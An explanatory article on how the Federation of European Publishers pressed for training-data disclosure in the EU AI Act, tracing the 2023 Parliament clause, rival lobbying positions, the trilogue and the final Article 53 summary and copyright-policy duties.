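# The Federation of European Publishers and training-data transparency in the EU AI Act

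## The federation, EU copyright law and Parliament's 2023 proposal

The Federation of European Publishers (FEP) is the umbrella body of Europe's national associations of book publishers. In 2023, while EU lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, FEP joined other creative-industry groups in pressing them to make AI developers disclose the works they train their models on. The final Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Any company or body that develops such a model and places it on the EU market must publish a summary of its training content. FEP had asked for a list of the individual works and where the developer obtained each one. Publishers, AI companies and lawyers still disagree about how useful a summary is to someone who owns the rights in a book.

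The Federation of European Publishers (FEP), founded in 1967, follows European legislation, above all on copyright, and advises its member associations. During the AI Act negotiations it had 29 member associations, whose publishers produce books, learned journals and educational materials. FEP's *Presentation* puts the industry's sales at about €23.9 billion for 2022, with some 575,000 new titles that year and more than half a million full-time jobs across the book trade. *About FEP* lists a director, a deputy director, a legal adviser and communications staff at the federation's Brussels office. Its spokespeople on AI in 2023 were Ricardo Franco Levi, then its president, and Quentin Deschandelliers, its legal adviser. By 2026 FEP had 31 member associations and Sonia Draga was president.

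### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes a proposed law, which the Council and the European Parliament then amend separately. In the Council, the governments of the member states agree a common position. In Parliament, members (MEPs) settle a draft in committee and then vote on it in plenary. Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission then meet in a trilogue, a closed negotiation, to turn the three versions of the law into one. Parliament and the Council must both approve the result.

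According to STM (2024), a trade association of scholarly publishers, the Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. Trilogues took up the second half of 2023, and the negotiators announced a deal on 8 December. A group can most easily get something new into a law before the trilogue, while one of the institutions is still writing its version. In the spring of 2023, when rightsholders began to worry in earnest about ChatGPT, Parliament was still writing its version, but the Commission and the Council had finished theirs.

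The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. The copyright rules it relies on are in directives, which each state has to write into its own law.

### The text and data mining exception

EU law gives rightsholders the exclusive right to authorise or prohibit copies of their works, including temporary and partial copies. Training a model usually means copying works into a dataset, formatting them and processing them (Verfassungsblog, 2025). This copying is generally illegal unless an exception applies or the developer has a licence.

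The 2019 Copyright Directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and rightsholders cannot stop them. Article 4 lets anyone, including commercial AI companies, mine works to which they have lawful access, unless the rightsholder has reserved its rights. For content on the public internet, a publisher can make this reservation, or opt-out, by machine-readable means, such as a file's metadata or a website's terms and conditions. A company then needs permission to train on the work.

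In practice the opt-out has been awkward to use. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the open licences, published *Key Issues* (2026) in response to a Commission consultation. *Key Issues* says that there is still no agreed standard for opt-outs and that developers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt, the file in which a website tells automated crawlers which pages to leave alone.

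A better standard would not show publishers whether AI companies had respected their reservations. Suppose a publisher reserves its rights on its own website, and a year later a company releases a model that can discuss one of the publisher's novels in detail. The company may have ignored the reservation. It may have taken the novel from another site that carried no reservation, or from a pirate library, which would fail the test of lawful access. Or it may have trained the model on reviews of the novel and not on the novel itself. The publisher can't easily tell these cases apart from the outside. Models do sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, but Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, a spring 2023 post on the legal publisher's blog, describes this as rare. The evidence needed to establish what happened is in the developer's records.

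The same post gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that drew on LAION-5B, a dataset anyone could inspect. Artists could look up their pictures through a website called Have I Been Trained and ask for them to be removed, and by late April 2023 the company running the site reported more than a billion removals. Book publishers could not search the training data of the leading chatbots in this way. OpenAI, for one, had refused to share details of its data. For this reason, the Federation of European Publishers' *FEP Statement on the COREPER adoption of the AI Act* calls transparency "essential to allow publishers to enforce their rights".

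### Does the exception cover AI training?

Everything above assumes that Article 4 applies to AI training. The directive predates ChatGPT by three years and does not mention generative AI.

Those who think the text and data mining exception applies to AI training argue that training meets the definition of such mining, which requires little more than an automated technique that analyses text and extracts patterns from it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has taken this view, according to CEPA, a think tank. Bonadio (2026) agrees in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, and also argues that training as such is not reproduction, because a model encodes statistical patterns and does not fix anyone's protected expression.

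The opposing argument is that lawmakers in 2019 were not asked to approve what generative models do. A researcher who mines ten thousand medical papers for links between drugs and side effects gets facts about medicine, and nobody reads those facts instead of the papers. A language model also takes in the wording, and can produce text that competes with the books it was trained on. CEPA reports that Parliament is exploring whether to make developers license copyrighted content, which suggests that its members don't consider the existing exception a fair answer.

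The question has now reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, in *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25). Like Company, which runs Hungarian news portals, sued Google in Budapest, alleging that Google had trained the Gemini models on its articles and that the Gemini chatbot reproduced them in answers to users. The Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training. On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, one of the Court of Justice's advocates general, published an independent opinion on how it should rule.

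According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar first advises the court not to answer the two questions about training, because he considers them hypothetical and therefore inadmissible. His first reason is that there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. His second is that Like Company relies on a special right that protects press publishers against the "online use" of their publications, and in his view "online use" does not include training.

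In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) then addresses the questions anyway, for completeness. Szpunar accepts, contrary to Bonadio, that training involves acts of reproduction, but concludes that Article 4 as a rule permits them. Szpunar also checks this reading against the three-step test, which allows copyright exceptions only in certain special cases, where they do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and do not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder. Szpunar finds that the test does not call for a different interpretation. FEP would presumably dispute that finding on the second and third steps. It says in its statement that generative AI "has already destabilised the market, flooding it with AI content", though it offers no figures. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) attacks the opinion's economics more generally,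 counting 34 premises about the market, 18 of them without a source. The central premise is that publishers are able to bargain, and Schrepel writes that no competition authority has found this.

The opinion is the best available indication of how EU law will treat training, but a fairly weak one. It does not bind the court, and Szpunar warns that on the hypothetical matters it sometimes offers "a provisional view only". The judges began deliberating in November and had not given judgment by early December 2026. If they follow his advice on admissibility, they may decide the case without ruling on training. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* had already called the scope of Article 4 "the billion-euro question" but doubted that the facts of this case raised it.

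Most of the opinion concerns when a chatbot that retrieves news articles and rewrites them for users infringes the press publishers' right. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Like Company does not claim copyright in the articles. Book publishers rely on copyright itself, so the point about "online use" would not defeat them, but the lack of evidence might. If Szpunar is right about Article 4, a publisher's control over training on lawfully accessed copies depends on its opt-out, and it needs to know whether the developer honoured that opt-out. If Szpunar is wrong, developers need permission for everything, but a publisher still has to show that its books were in the training data before it can claim anything.

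### Eleven days in April 2023

Neither the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act nor the Council's position of December 2022 put any copyright duty on AI developers. *Has copyright caught up with the AI Act?* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, finds the Commission's omission unsurprising, because the text and data mining exception was new and member states had two years to bring it into national law. The Council finished its version within days of ChatGPT's release. Asked later about AI and copyright, the Commission answered that it was "not planning to revise" the 2019 copyright directive. Parliament's draft of the AI Act was therefore the only realistic place for new EU rules on training data in early 2023.

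In February 2023 Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two MEPs leading Parliament's work on the AI Act, told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth. By mid-April that had changed. Coulter and Mukherjee's Reuters article, *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, describes how a small group of MEPs wrote the new rules in 11 days. On 17 April Tudorache and the other lead MEP, Brando Benifei, proposed requiring companies with generative AI systems to disclose any copyrighted material used to train them. The proposal won cross-party support.

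Axel Voss, a conservative MEP, wanted to go further and make companies ask rightsholders for permission before using their works, which would in effect have replaced the opt-out with an opt-in for AI training. The group rejected this as too restrictive and likely to hold back a young industry. The MEPs chose instead to leave the copyright rules unchanged and add a duty to disclose.

The account is based on interviews with four lawmakers and two other people close to the talks. Its description of the 17 April proposal comes from four people who were present and spoke anonymously. The account mentions no publishers' organisation, but this is weak evidence about FEP's influence either way, because a report on what happened inside the meetings would not necessarily record who had written to the MEPs beforehand.

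The leaked draft that Wolters Kluwer examined required providers to publish "a summary" of their use of copyrighted training data. By the committee vote on 11 May, the summary had to be "sufficiently detailed", and Parliament adopted the clause with that phrase on 14 June as Article 28b(4)(c). The clause applied to providers of foundation models meant for generative AI. "Foundation models" was Parliament's term for roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. These providers had to "document and make publicly available a sufficiently detailed summary" of their "use of training data protected under copyright law", "without prejudice to national or Union legislation on copyright".

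The clause's opening words kept it from changing copyright law, so it gave publishers no new right to refuse the use of their works or to be paid for it. Freshfields pointed out that the EU has no copyright register and that national laws differ, so deciding which training data is "protected" can take legal analysis and sometimes a lawsuit. The clause did not say how much detail was sufficient, how often a provider should update the summary, or how disclosure would fit with trade secrets. A provider that failed to comply still risked a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of annual turnover, whichever was higher.

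Wolters Kluwer went further in its comment on the leaked draft. It wrote that the duty would be "impossible to comply with" if it meant listing all or most copyrighted works and their owners, because the threshold for protection is low, ownership is split by territory and ownership data is poor. MEPs had also added the duty at the last minute, so nobody had assessed its likely effects. Wolters Kluwer instead suggested a duty to make best efforts to give rightsholders enough access to datasets to exercise their opt-outs.

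That objection is strongest for the open web, where any blog post or photograph may be copyrighted, and weaker for books. Most commercially published books have an ISBN, a standard identifying number, and appear in trade catalogues under a named publisher, so a developer that acquired a collection of books could often list the titles without working out who owned the rights to each. Book text scraped from miscellaneous web pages would be much harder to trace. Article 28b(4)(c) did not distinguish between acquired collections and scraped text. FEP welcomed the provision and asked for more. Article 53 of the final Act kept the provision's central phrase, "sufficiently detailed summary", and extended the summary to all training content, copyrighted or not.

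## What the publishers demanded and how their opponents answered

The publishers' main demand was access to a detailed list of the books and articles used to train generative AI, with information about where providers had collected them. FEP's president, Ricardo Franco Levi, made this demand in *Book publishers welcome the adoption of the AI Act*, a press release from 14 June 2023, the day Parliament adopted its version of the law. FEP called Parliament's text "a positive first step" but argued that a "detailed summary" of the training data would not let rightsholders protect their rights.

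A publisher would need the titles to learn that a developer had used its books. It would also need to know where the developer collected them to help work out whether the use was lawful, since the text and data mining exception covers only works to which the developer has lawful access. A list of titles alone would not show whether a novel came from a licensed database or a pirate site.

Levi also wanted the trilogue negotiators to prevent "data laundering". FEP did not define the phrase, but by analogy with money laundering it suggests passing works through an intermediary until their origin no longer shows. For example, Wolters Kluwer reported that the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion had apparently paid LAION, a German non-profit, to produce its training dataset. Rightsholders cannot opt out of scientific mining under Article 3 of the Copyright Directive, so a company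 that commissioned its dataset from a research body might hope to escape the opt-outs that apply to commercial mining under Article 4. Wolters Kluwer doubted that this would work for Stable Diffusion and thought that at least part of the mining probably fell under Article 4. A publisher can argue this only if it can trace a work back to whoever first copied it.

### The joint statements of July and October 2023

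On 19 July 2023, during the trilogues, FEP and eleven other organisations set out the demand in more detail. The group included authors' societies, newspaper and music publishers, record companies, film producers and photo agencies. IFPI, the recording industry's federation, published their joint statement, *European creators and right holders call for meaningful transparency obligations* (2023). The twelve wanted developers and deployers of AI systems to keep detailed records, from the start of development, of the works they used and the basis on which they had accessed them, and to make these records available to rightsholders.

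The signatories also wanted the duty to cover every system that is available in the EU or whose output people use there, wherever it was trained. Without this, they warned, there would be "AI laundering", in which a company trains its model in a country with looser copyright rules and then sells it in Europe.

Their boldest request was that the law presume a developer had used the works in question if it failed to keep records. A publisher suing for infringement normally has to use the developer's own records to prove copying, so a developer with no records is safer than one with good records. The presumption would reverse this by requiring a developer without records to show that it had not used the work. The twelve did not say how far the presumption should reach, and taken literally, it could cover any work that a claimant named.

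The July signatories somewhat overstated Parliament's text when they described it as a duty to record training data and make it available in enough detail for rightsholders to enforce their rights. Parliament had asked only for a summary, as FEP had pointed out five weeks earlier.

FEP added a political argument in *The EU must act now*, a joint statement with the European Writers' Council and the European and International Booksellers Federation, published on 18 October 2023 for the Frankfurt Book Fair. The three groups wrote, without citing a source, that developers had illegally used "millions of copyright-protected books". They also wrote that the resulting models made it easy to mass-produce misleading content that could undermine European democracy, and that transparency about training data therefore mattered to citizens as well as the book trade.

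The democracy argument is the weakest part of their case. A list of the novels in a training set would help a publisher decide whether to sue, but would do little to help a voter judge whether a chatbot's answer about an election was true. The statement is more useful where it proposes a standard, that disclosure should let a rightsholder assess whether its work was used. The three organisations also claimed that such disclosure would be "technologically simple", because it relied on data that developers "already collect and organise".

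### Where the authors parted from the publishers

The European Writers' Council, which represents writers' and translators' associations, signed the October statement but wanted much more than FEP did. Its April *EWC Statement on Artificial "Intelligence" based on theft* (2023) had called for consent in place of a "dysfunctional opt-out". Its *second Statement on the AI Act Proposal* (2023), in July, denied that the text and data mining exception covered generative AI. It asked for proof of legitimate use for each copyrighted work, and for the immediate shutdown of existing programs "if based on theft".

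Thirteen organisations of writers, translators, journalists, actors, musicians and other creative workers, including CIAM, an international council of music creators, issued the *Joint Statement on AI and Draft AI Act* on 26 September 2023. They wanted their members to be able to give or withhold consent before a company trained on their work, and to negotiate the pay and the scope, purpose and length of the use. They asked for the same control over voices, images and personal data, which matter more to an actor or an audiobook narrator than to a publisher. They also wanted strict labels on AI-generated content and objected to broad exceptions for artistic or satirical works.

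The same thirteen wrote again on 23 November, in the European Writers' Council's *For an innovation and creator friendly AI Act* (2023). They asked that companies deploying generative AI prove that its training had complied with the law. This would shift the burden of proof in every case, whereas the July presumption would have shifted it only where records were missing. Read literally, the demand would apply to a bank that uses another company's chatbot and knows nothing about its training, so they probably meant developers.

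The authors also asked for the AI Act not to mention Article 4 of the Copyright Directive, because the opt-out had "yet to prove" its legitimacy and effectiveness. FEP, by contrast, had welcomed Parliament's emphasis on respecting copyright, "which includes the possibility for rightholders to opt-out". The difference matters because a reference to Article 4 in the Act would support the view that the exception covers AI training. The writers' council rejected that view, and the October statement with FEP took no position on it.

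Publishers and authors have partly different interests. A publisher that holds the necessary rights can opt out and then sell licences to AI companies. An author gets a share only if the contract provides for one. Wolters Kluwer cites a warning from the writers Trendacosta and Doctorow that dominant companies in the creative industries would make artists sign away their "training rights" for reduced pay. Authors who fear this have reason to want consent and remuneration written into law, while an effective opt-out can be enough for their publishers.

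### Did developers need permission?

FEP's case for a list of works rests on three claims:

- AI developers copied books without permission.
- Publishers cannot enforce their rights unless they know which books.
- Developers already hold this information and could easily disclose it.

If all three are true, it is hard to justify a law that stops short of the individual work. Opponents disputed each of them.

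The technology industry answered the complaint about permission by arguing that developers generally didn't need it. Bitkom (2023), the German digital industry association, argued in a position paper that Article 4, with its opt-out, already strikes a fair balance. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade body, agreed. *AI Act Under Threat from Pointless Copyright Demands*, a post on its policy blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, gave examples of opt-outs in use. Radio France, the television channel TF1, the newspaper Les Échos and the broadcaster France Médias Monde had blocked OpenAI from training on their content. OpenAI and Google had introduced tools that let website owners opt out. CCIA added that some publishers had used their opt-outs to negotiate paid agreements.

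CCIA had argued in the spring, in the Disruptive Competition Project's *Europe's AI Act Risks Being Derailed by Last-minute Copyright Debate*, that the exception was if anything too narrow, because it put European developers at a disadvantage against American ones. The European Alliance for Research Excellence, whose members include library organisations, a start-up association and the software lobby BSA, warned in *European researchers and innovators call for EU to reconsider copyright obligations* (2023) that opt-outs could worsen bias in AI systems by narrowing the range of data. It still considered the opt-out a sufficient safeguard for rightsholders.

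CCIA's examples don't carry over well to books. Broadcasters and newspapers publish on their own websites and can tell crawlers to stay away. A novel's text may not be on the publisher's site at all but may be available in full on a pirate site, whose owner controls its robots.txt file. In July 2023 the European Writers' Council said that no functioning opt-out notices existed anywhere in the book sector. An opt-out also can't undo past training, and according to the October statement, existing models had used books "for years".

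The publishers' claim is strong for pirated copies, because the exception does not cover them. In a 2023 press release, FEP asserted without giving evidence that developers often obtained works without the rightsholders' knowledge, "even through illegal websites". In March 2026, FEP said in *Creative sectors need less good sentiments and more enforcement against generative AI* that US court cases had since shown developers choosing to get books from illegal sources rather than from publishers. The claim is much weaker for lawfully accessible copies, because it depends on the disputed scope of Article 4 and on whether the publisher had opted out.

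### Do publishers need to know the titles?

Bitkom wanted to delete Parliament's summary requirement and instead have providers publish a report on how each model complied with Article 4. Such a report could describe a developer's policy on opt-outs, but a publisher could not use it to check whether the developer had followed the policy. FEP's description of generative AI as a "black-box", even for rightsholders who had opted out, would apply as much under Bitkom's proposal as with no disclosure at all.

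The open-knowledge groups had a better argument, because they too wanted transparency. On 23 October 2023, the day before a round of the trilogue, Creative Commons and COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and freer use of copyrighted works, published the *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023), joined by Wikimedia Europe. The groups supported disclosure about all training data, copyrighted or not, and welcomed a duty on developers to publish their copyright policies. But they opposed making developers "literally list out every item", which they said was neither practical nor necessary for checking opt-outs.

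In a post on 7 November, COMMUNIA said developers should list the websites and other sources from which they took their data, along with the opt-out protocols they had respected. It argued that a list of every entry in a dataset would add nothing to an assessment of compliance with opt-outs or lawful access.

A list of domains is largely enough for material on a publisher's own website. A newspaper that finds its domain on the list, and knows when and by what protocol it reserved its rights, has most of what it needs to challenge the developer, even without the headline of every article.

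Buick (2025), in *Copyright and AI training data*, recounts that OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model announced in 2020, listed the main sources of training data: a filtered collection of web pages called Common Crawl, a smaller web dataset, Wikipedia and two datasets of books. A publisher could learn from this list that OpenAI had used books, but not whether its own were among them. For GPT-4, the company said only that it had used publicly available data and data licensed from third parties.

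A list of sources can show that a developer used a pirate library, which may be enough for a regulator to act on. But a novel's publisher still has to connect the novel to that library before it can sue. COMMUNIA was therefore right about checking a developer's general conduct but underestimated what an individual book publisher needs to bring a claim.

### Is disclosure as simple as the publishers said?

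Bitkom argued that providers could not feasibly assess the copyright status of every piece of training data in every country. CCIA objected that the requirement would in some cases amount to "a summary of half the internet".

Bitkom's objection is stronger against Parliament's clause than against FEP's demand, because a provider that listed all the books it had used would not have to work out which were protected by copyright. COMMUNIA and Creative Commons avoided the problem in much the same way, by asking for disclosure about all training data. COMMUNIA called Parliament's restriction to copyrighted data arbitrary and possibly unworkable.

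The volume of data is a harder problem. Buick notes that a summary could in theory give the title, author, web address and date of each item, but that this information is often wrong or missing, especially for data scraped from the web. Supplying it would take considerable resources, which might drive out smaller developers and leave the market to the largest. The open-knowledge groups shared this worry and asked for lighter duties on small firms, non-commercial projects and open-source models. In the notice of its position paper on AI, FEP also describes the transparency obligations it wants as "proportionate", but it doesn't say what burden on a small developer would be too much.

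Developers also may not always have the records. Buick cites a Washington Post investigation which found that many companies keep no internal records of their training data, for fear that these could become evidence of copyright or data protection breaches. Bitkom proposed a much lighter reporting duty and wanted even that to apply only where providers had the necessary information about the training process, which suggests that some providers did not have it readily available.

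FEP and its partners overstated their case when they called disclosure technologically simple. They offered no technical evidence, and a developer may hold billions of words without a usable record of their sources. The claim is more plausible for collections of published books.

The July statement offers a better reply. If the law required records from the start of development, and presumed use where they were missing, developers would have a strong reason to keep a catalogue as they went along. For models already trained, the rule would only expose their developers to the presumption. The idea reappears in the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a non-binding resolution adopted in March 2026 that, according to FEP, proposes a presumption of use whenever an AI company is not transparent about its training data.

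### Trade secrets and who should see the list

Even if a complete list is possible, a developer may have good reasons to keep it private. Bitkom warned that disclosure could expose trade secrets, and drafted a clause exempting them and any other confidential or proprietary information. The clause was broad enough to let a provider withhold almost anything it had not already published.

OpenAI had cited competition and safety as its reasons for saying so little about GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said in March 2023 that details of the training data would help other people replicate the company's models, and that some of those people might be careless or malicious. Buick finds both arguments largely unconvincing, because protecting a company from imitators is only occasionally in the public interest, and a government worried about dangerous models would do better to restrict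 access to their weights, the numerical parameters that make them work. Buick adds that many observers suspect a simpler motive, avoiding liability for infringement.

COMMUNIA answered the trade-secret objection in January 2024, after the trilogue negotiators had reached their deal. COMMUNIA's *AI Act* (2024) compared the agreed summary to the list of ingredients on a bottle of Coca-Cola, which has never given away the recipe. The comparison works for a summary that names the main datasets, but less well for the list FEP wanted, which would have named everything in the training data and where the company got it.

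FEP did not mention trade secrets in any of the three statements it issued or signed between June and October 2023. The July statement does point towards a compromise, since it asks developers to make their records available to rightsholders rather than publish them. Levi's demand for "access" to a list could have worked in the same way. A developer might show a publisher the entries for its own books, under a duty of confidence, without revealing the rest to competitors.

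COMMUNIA opposed limiting disclosure to rightsholders. It argued that almost everyone who publishes online is a rightsholder, so no authority could practically handle all their requests. It also argued that researchers and policymakers need to know what went into a model, and that the restriction would privilege one group, which would do little with the information except use it as "leverage in negotiations with AI developers".

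FEP would probably accept the description and see nothing wrong with it. In 2026 it called transparency a precondition for "any licensing or enforcement". But the two sides wanted disclosure for different purposes, and this affects how much detail each needed. A researcher studying bias can learn a lot from a public account of the main sources, while a publisher negotiating a licence would get more from a confidential list of which of its titles were used.

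### Did copyright belong in the AI Act?

Bitkom and CCIA also argued that copyright rules did not belong in the AI Act. Bitkom described the Act as a law on product safety and market entry, and wanted copyright rules, if Europe needed more of them, in a separate law. In BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* of 27 November 2023, CCIA and five other industry associations called the extra copyright requirements "out of place" in a law focused on health, safety and fundamental rights, and complained that no impact assessment or consultation supported them.

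The opponents were right about the impact assessment. The publishers replied in the October statement that rules were needed now because "damage is already done". This is a reason to act quickly, but it doesn't show that the duty they wanted would work.

The publishers had a better reason for choosing the AI Act, even if they never put it in quite these terms. Copyright is territorial, so a European publisher may struggle to use European copyright law against copying done on servers in the United States. The AI Act is a product law, which made it look like the wrong law to Bitkom, but a product law can set conditions for anything sold in the EU, wherever it was made. The July signatories wanted this when they asked for record-keeping duties "regardless of the jurisdiction" of training.

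No one was offering a separate copyright law in 2023 either, and CCIA did not want one. In its spring post, CCIA argued that the existing copyright rules "perfectly fit the age of artificial intelligence", and CCIA Europe (2026) was still urging the Commission in June 2026 not to "reopen the rulebook".

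## How the text became Article 53 and what the publishers contributed

Parliament's clause of June 2023 would have required providers to summarise only their use of copyrighted training data. Article 53(1)(d) of the final Act requires them to summarise everything they trained on. Article 53(1)(c) also requires them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which Parliament had not proposed. The Spanish government included early versions of both changes in a paper it sent to the other member states in October 2023.

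### The Spanish presidency's proposal

Spain held the Council's rotating six-month presidency in the second half of 2023, so it negotiated with Parliament on behalf of the member states' governments. After three trilogues, the negotiators had settled only the less controversial parts of the Act. On 17 October, a week before the fourth trilogue, the presidency sent the member states' ambassadors a note with possible compromises on foundation models (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023).

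One paragraph dealt with copyright. Providers would summarise "the content used for training", whether or not copyright protected it, and a new EU office would supply a template. They would also have to publish "information about their policies to manage copyright-related aspects" and "demonstrate that they have taken adequate measures" to train their models in line with EU copyright law, and in particular to respect opt-outs.

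The wider scope addressed the complaint that providers could not tell which of their data was protected. It did not disadvantage publishers, because "the content" still included their books. The duty to demonstrate adequate measures could have helped publishers more, because a provider would have had to produce evidence about its training.

That duty was still in a draft from November. Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI and copyright* quotes the draft and predicts that it would "significantly strengthen the position of creators and rights holders". But on 28 November the presidency sent the ambassadors another note, which the Council of the European Union (2023) issued under the same title as the first, and the duty was gone. Providers now had only to "put in place a policy to respect Union copyright law", including opt-outs. They would still have to show the Commission that they met their obligations,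 but that now meant showing that they had a policy. The draft article also no longer required them to publish anything about that policy, although the covering note still described the summary as including it.

### Three governments object to binding rules

Between the two notes, the Act nearly lost all its proposed rules on foundation models. On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing them. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, the three countries wanted a code of conduct instead, with penalties only after repeated breaches. Developers would publish technical information about their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies. The account doesn't mention a summary of training content.

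The three governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI systems, not in the technology itself. That argument is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it fits copyright poorly because the copying takes place during training, before anyone applies the model.

Some were less hostile to disclosure than others. Bitkom reports that the German government had itself proposed that providers give information about how they handled copyright and training data. It wanted the duty to be proportionate and technically feasible, and to leave room for security and legitimate confidentiality.

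On 29 September the SNE, the French book publishers' association and a member of FEP, joined dozens of other cultural organisations in a letter to the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne. The signatories asked France to defend Parliament's clause rather than rally other member states against it, and to strengthen it with a detailed list of works and their sources, which developers would keep available to rightsholders. They also used FEP's phrase "data laundering". CEPIC's *Let's build a world-class AI that respects literary and artistic property rights* (2023), a notice from an association of picture agencies, says that France had recently expressed reservations about the transparency duties.

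The letter did not change the government's course. On 17 November, the day before the joint paper, French cultural groups appealed to the government again. The version published by the performers' rights society Adami, *Intelligence artificielle* (2023), contrasts France's reported position with President Macron's recent remark that "we are right to defend copyright in artificial intelligence". The groups argued that France should keep the transparency duty even if its general position on foundation models prevailed. Ten days later the French technology industry made the opposite request. Numeum's *Intelligence artificielle* (2023) called for studies of the likely effects first and warned against a last-minute copyright deal in Brussels.

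Parliament wanted the rules in the Act itself. Its negotiator Brando Benifei said on 15 November that leaving them to later decisions was "not the desired scenario". In its note of 28 November, the presidency proposed a compromise that would place binding but "very limited obligations" on every general-purpose AI model and leave codes of practice to fill in the detail. The ambassadors gave the presidency a revised mandate on 29 November and 1 December, and the last trilogue ran from 6 to 8 December.

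Wolters Kluwer's *A first look at the copyright relevant parts in the final AI Act compromise* quotes the two copyright duties from a draft that Politico published on 6 December, and treats this wording as the agreed language. The wording is identical to that in the note of 28 November. The negotiators argued over general-purpose models until the end, but apparently left the copyright wording as the presidency had drafted it.

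### What "sufficiently detailed" came to mean

Parliament had never said how much detail was sufficient. Under a recital that emerged in the last weeks of the negotiations, the summary should be "comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". A provider could name the "main data collections" it had used and describe its other sources in a narrative, which was a clear rejection of FEP's itemised list.

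Wolters Kluwer considered a narrative report "perfectly reasonable" and thought it would let outsiders determine whether a provider had used lawfully accessible sources. A publisher still could not learn from such a report which of its books the provider had used.

After the December deal, officials still had to align the recitals with the articles, and France used this period to reopen debate on the public summary of training data. COMMUNIA, citing *Le Monde*, reports that the French government thought the summary would violate the trade secrets of developers such as Mistral, a French AI company. France wanted a third party to collect rightsholders' requests and pass them to the companies. COMMUNIA replied that the recital already dealt with trade secrets by not requiring technical detail.

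COMMUNIA also rightly objected that the public would lose access to the information. The French idea was less obviously bad for book publishers. In July 2023 FEP and its partners had asked developers to make their records available to rightsholders, not necessarily to the public. A third party that could make developers say truthfully whether they had trained on, for example, 400 particular titles would have been closer to that request than a public list of datasets. But COMMUNIA's account gives no sign that France meant to grant such a power, and a body that could only forward letters would have been useless.

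France did not get the third party it had wanted. The presidency's consolidated text, which the Council of the European Union (2024) issued on 26 January, kept the public summary. Sidley's *Unofficial Final Text of EU AI Act Released* (2024) notes that a version had leaked four days earlier. The ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February. Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) says that France "backed down" on copyright transparency. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, France followed Germany in supporting the deal in exchange for regular updates to the threshold for the riskiest models and a mention of business secrecy in a recital.

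The effect is visible in recital 107. In December its key sentence began simply with "This summary should be comprehensive". The January text, which Holistic AI's *Recital 107* reproduces in its final form, differs in three places:

- The sentence now opens with "the need to protect trade secrets and confidential business information", which providers should take into account.
- "Comprehensive" has become "generally comprehensive".
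- The summary has a stated purpose, to help "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise and enforce their rights".

Agence Europe attributes the mention of trade secrets to France. It is not known who asked for the words about copyright holders. They may have been meant to balance the French addition, since both appeared in the same round of drafting, but the presidency's covering note mentions only trade secrets.

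With the two additions, a publisher can argue that a summary is not "sufficiently detailed" if it doesn't help enforce copyright, and a provider can answer that more detail would reveal its trade secrets. Neither argument is decisive, because recitals guide interpretation without creating duties, but Article 53 itself gives the publisher some support. It expressly protects trade secrets in point (b), which covers the information that providers give to companies building on their models, but not in point (d), which covers the public summary.

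### The final wording

Point (d) did not change again after 28 November. Point (c) became slightly stricter between the December compromise and the published Act. In the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53* page, providers must have a policy to "comply with" the law, where the draft had "respect". The policy covers "related rights", such as those of record producers, as well as copyright. The words "where applicable" no longer qualify the use of state-of-the-art technologies to identify opt-outs.

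Article 53 exempts providers of open-source models from some of its documentation duties, but they must still publish a summary of the content used for training and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. According to the recitals, this is because a company can release a model openly without revealing much about what it trained on.

Recital 106 says that any provider placing a model on the EU market must have a copyright policy, "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the training took place. The recital's aim is to prevent providers from gaining an advantage in Europe by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere. COMMUNIA questioned how the EU could apply its copyright law to copying done abroad without an international agreement. Wolters Kluwer thought the intervention necessary but noted that it might widen copyright law through a recital in a different kind of law.

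Recital 108 says that the AI Office should check whether a provider has a policy and has published a summary, "without verifying or proceeding to a work-by-work assessment" of the training data. It also says that the Act does not change how copyright is enforced. A publisher that suspects infringement still has to sue and prove its case under the existing rules.

The table compares these provisions with what FEP had sought, alone or with its partners in the July 2023 statement.

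| Demand | Result in the Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Itemised list of works (FEP, June 2023) | A general summary; the AI Office does no work-by-work check | Refused |
| Source of each work (FEP, June 2023) | The main datasets, with a narrative account of other sources; nothing links a title to its source | Mostly refused |
| Records from the start of development, open to rightsholders (July 2023) | Technical documentation of training, for authorities on request; many open-source models exempt | Small part granted |
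| Reach beyond the EU (July 2023) | Copyright policy required for any model placed on the EU market, wherever the provider trained it (recital 106) | Largely granted |
| Presumption of use where records are missing (July 2023) | Nothing | Refused |
| Respect for opt-outs (FEP, June 2023) | Copyright policy must identify and comply with them | Granted |

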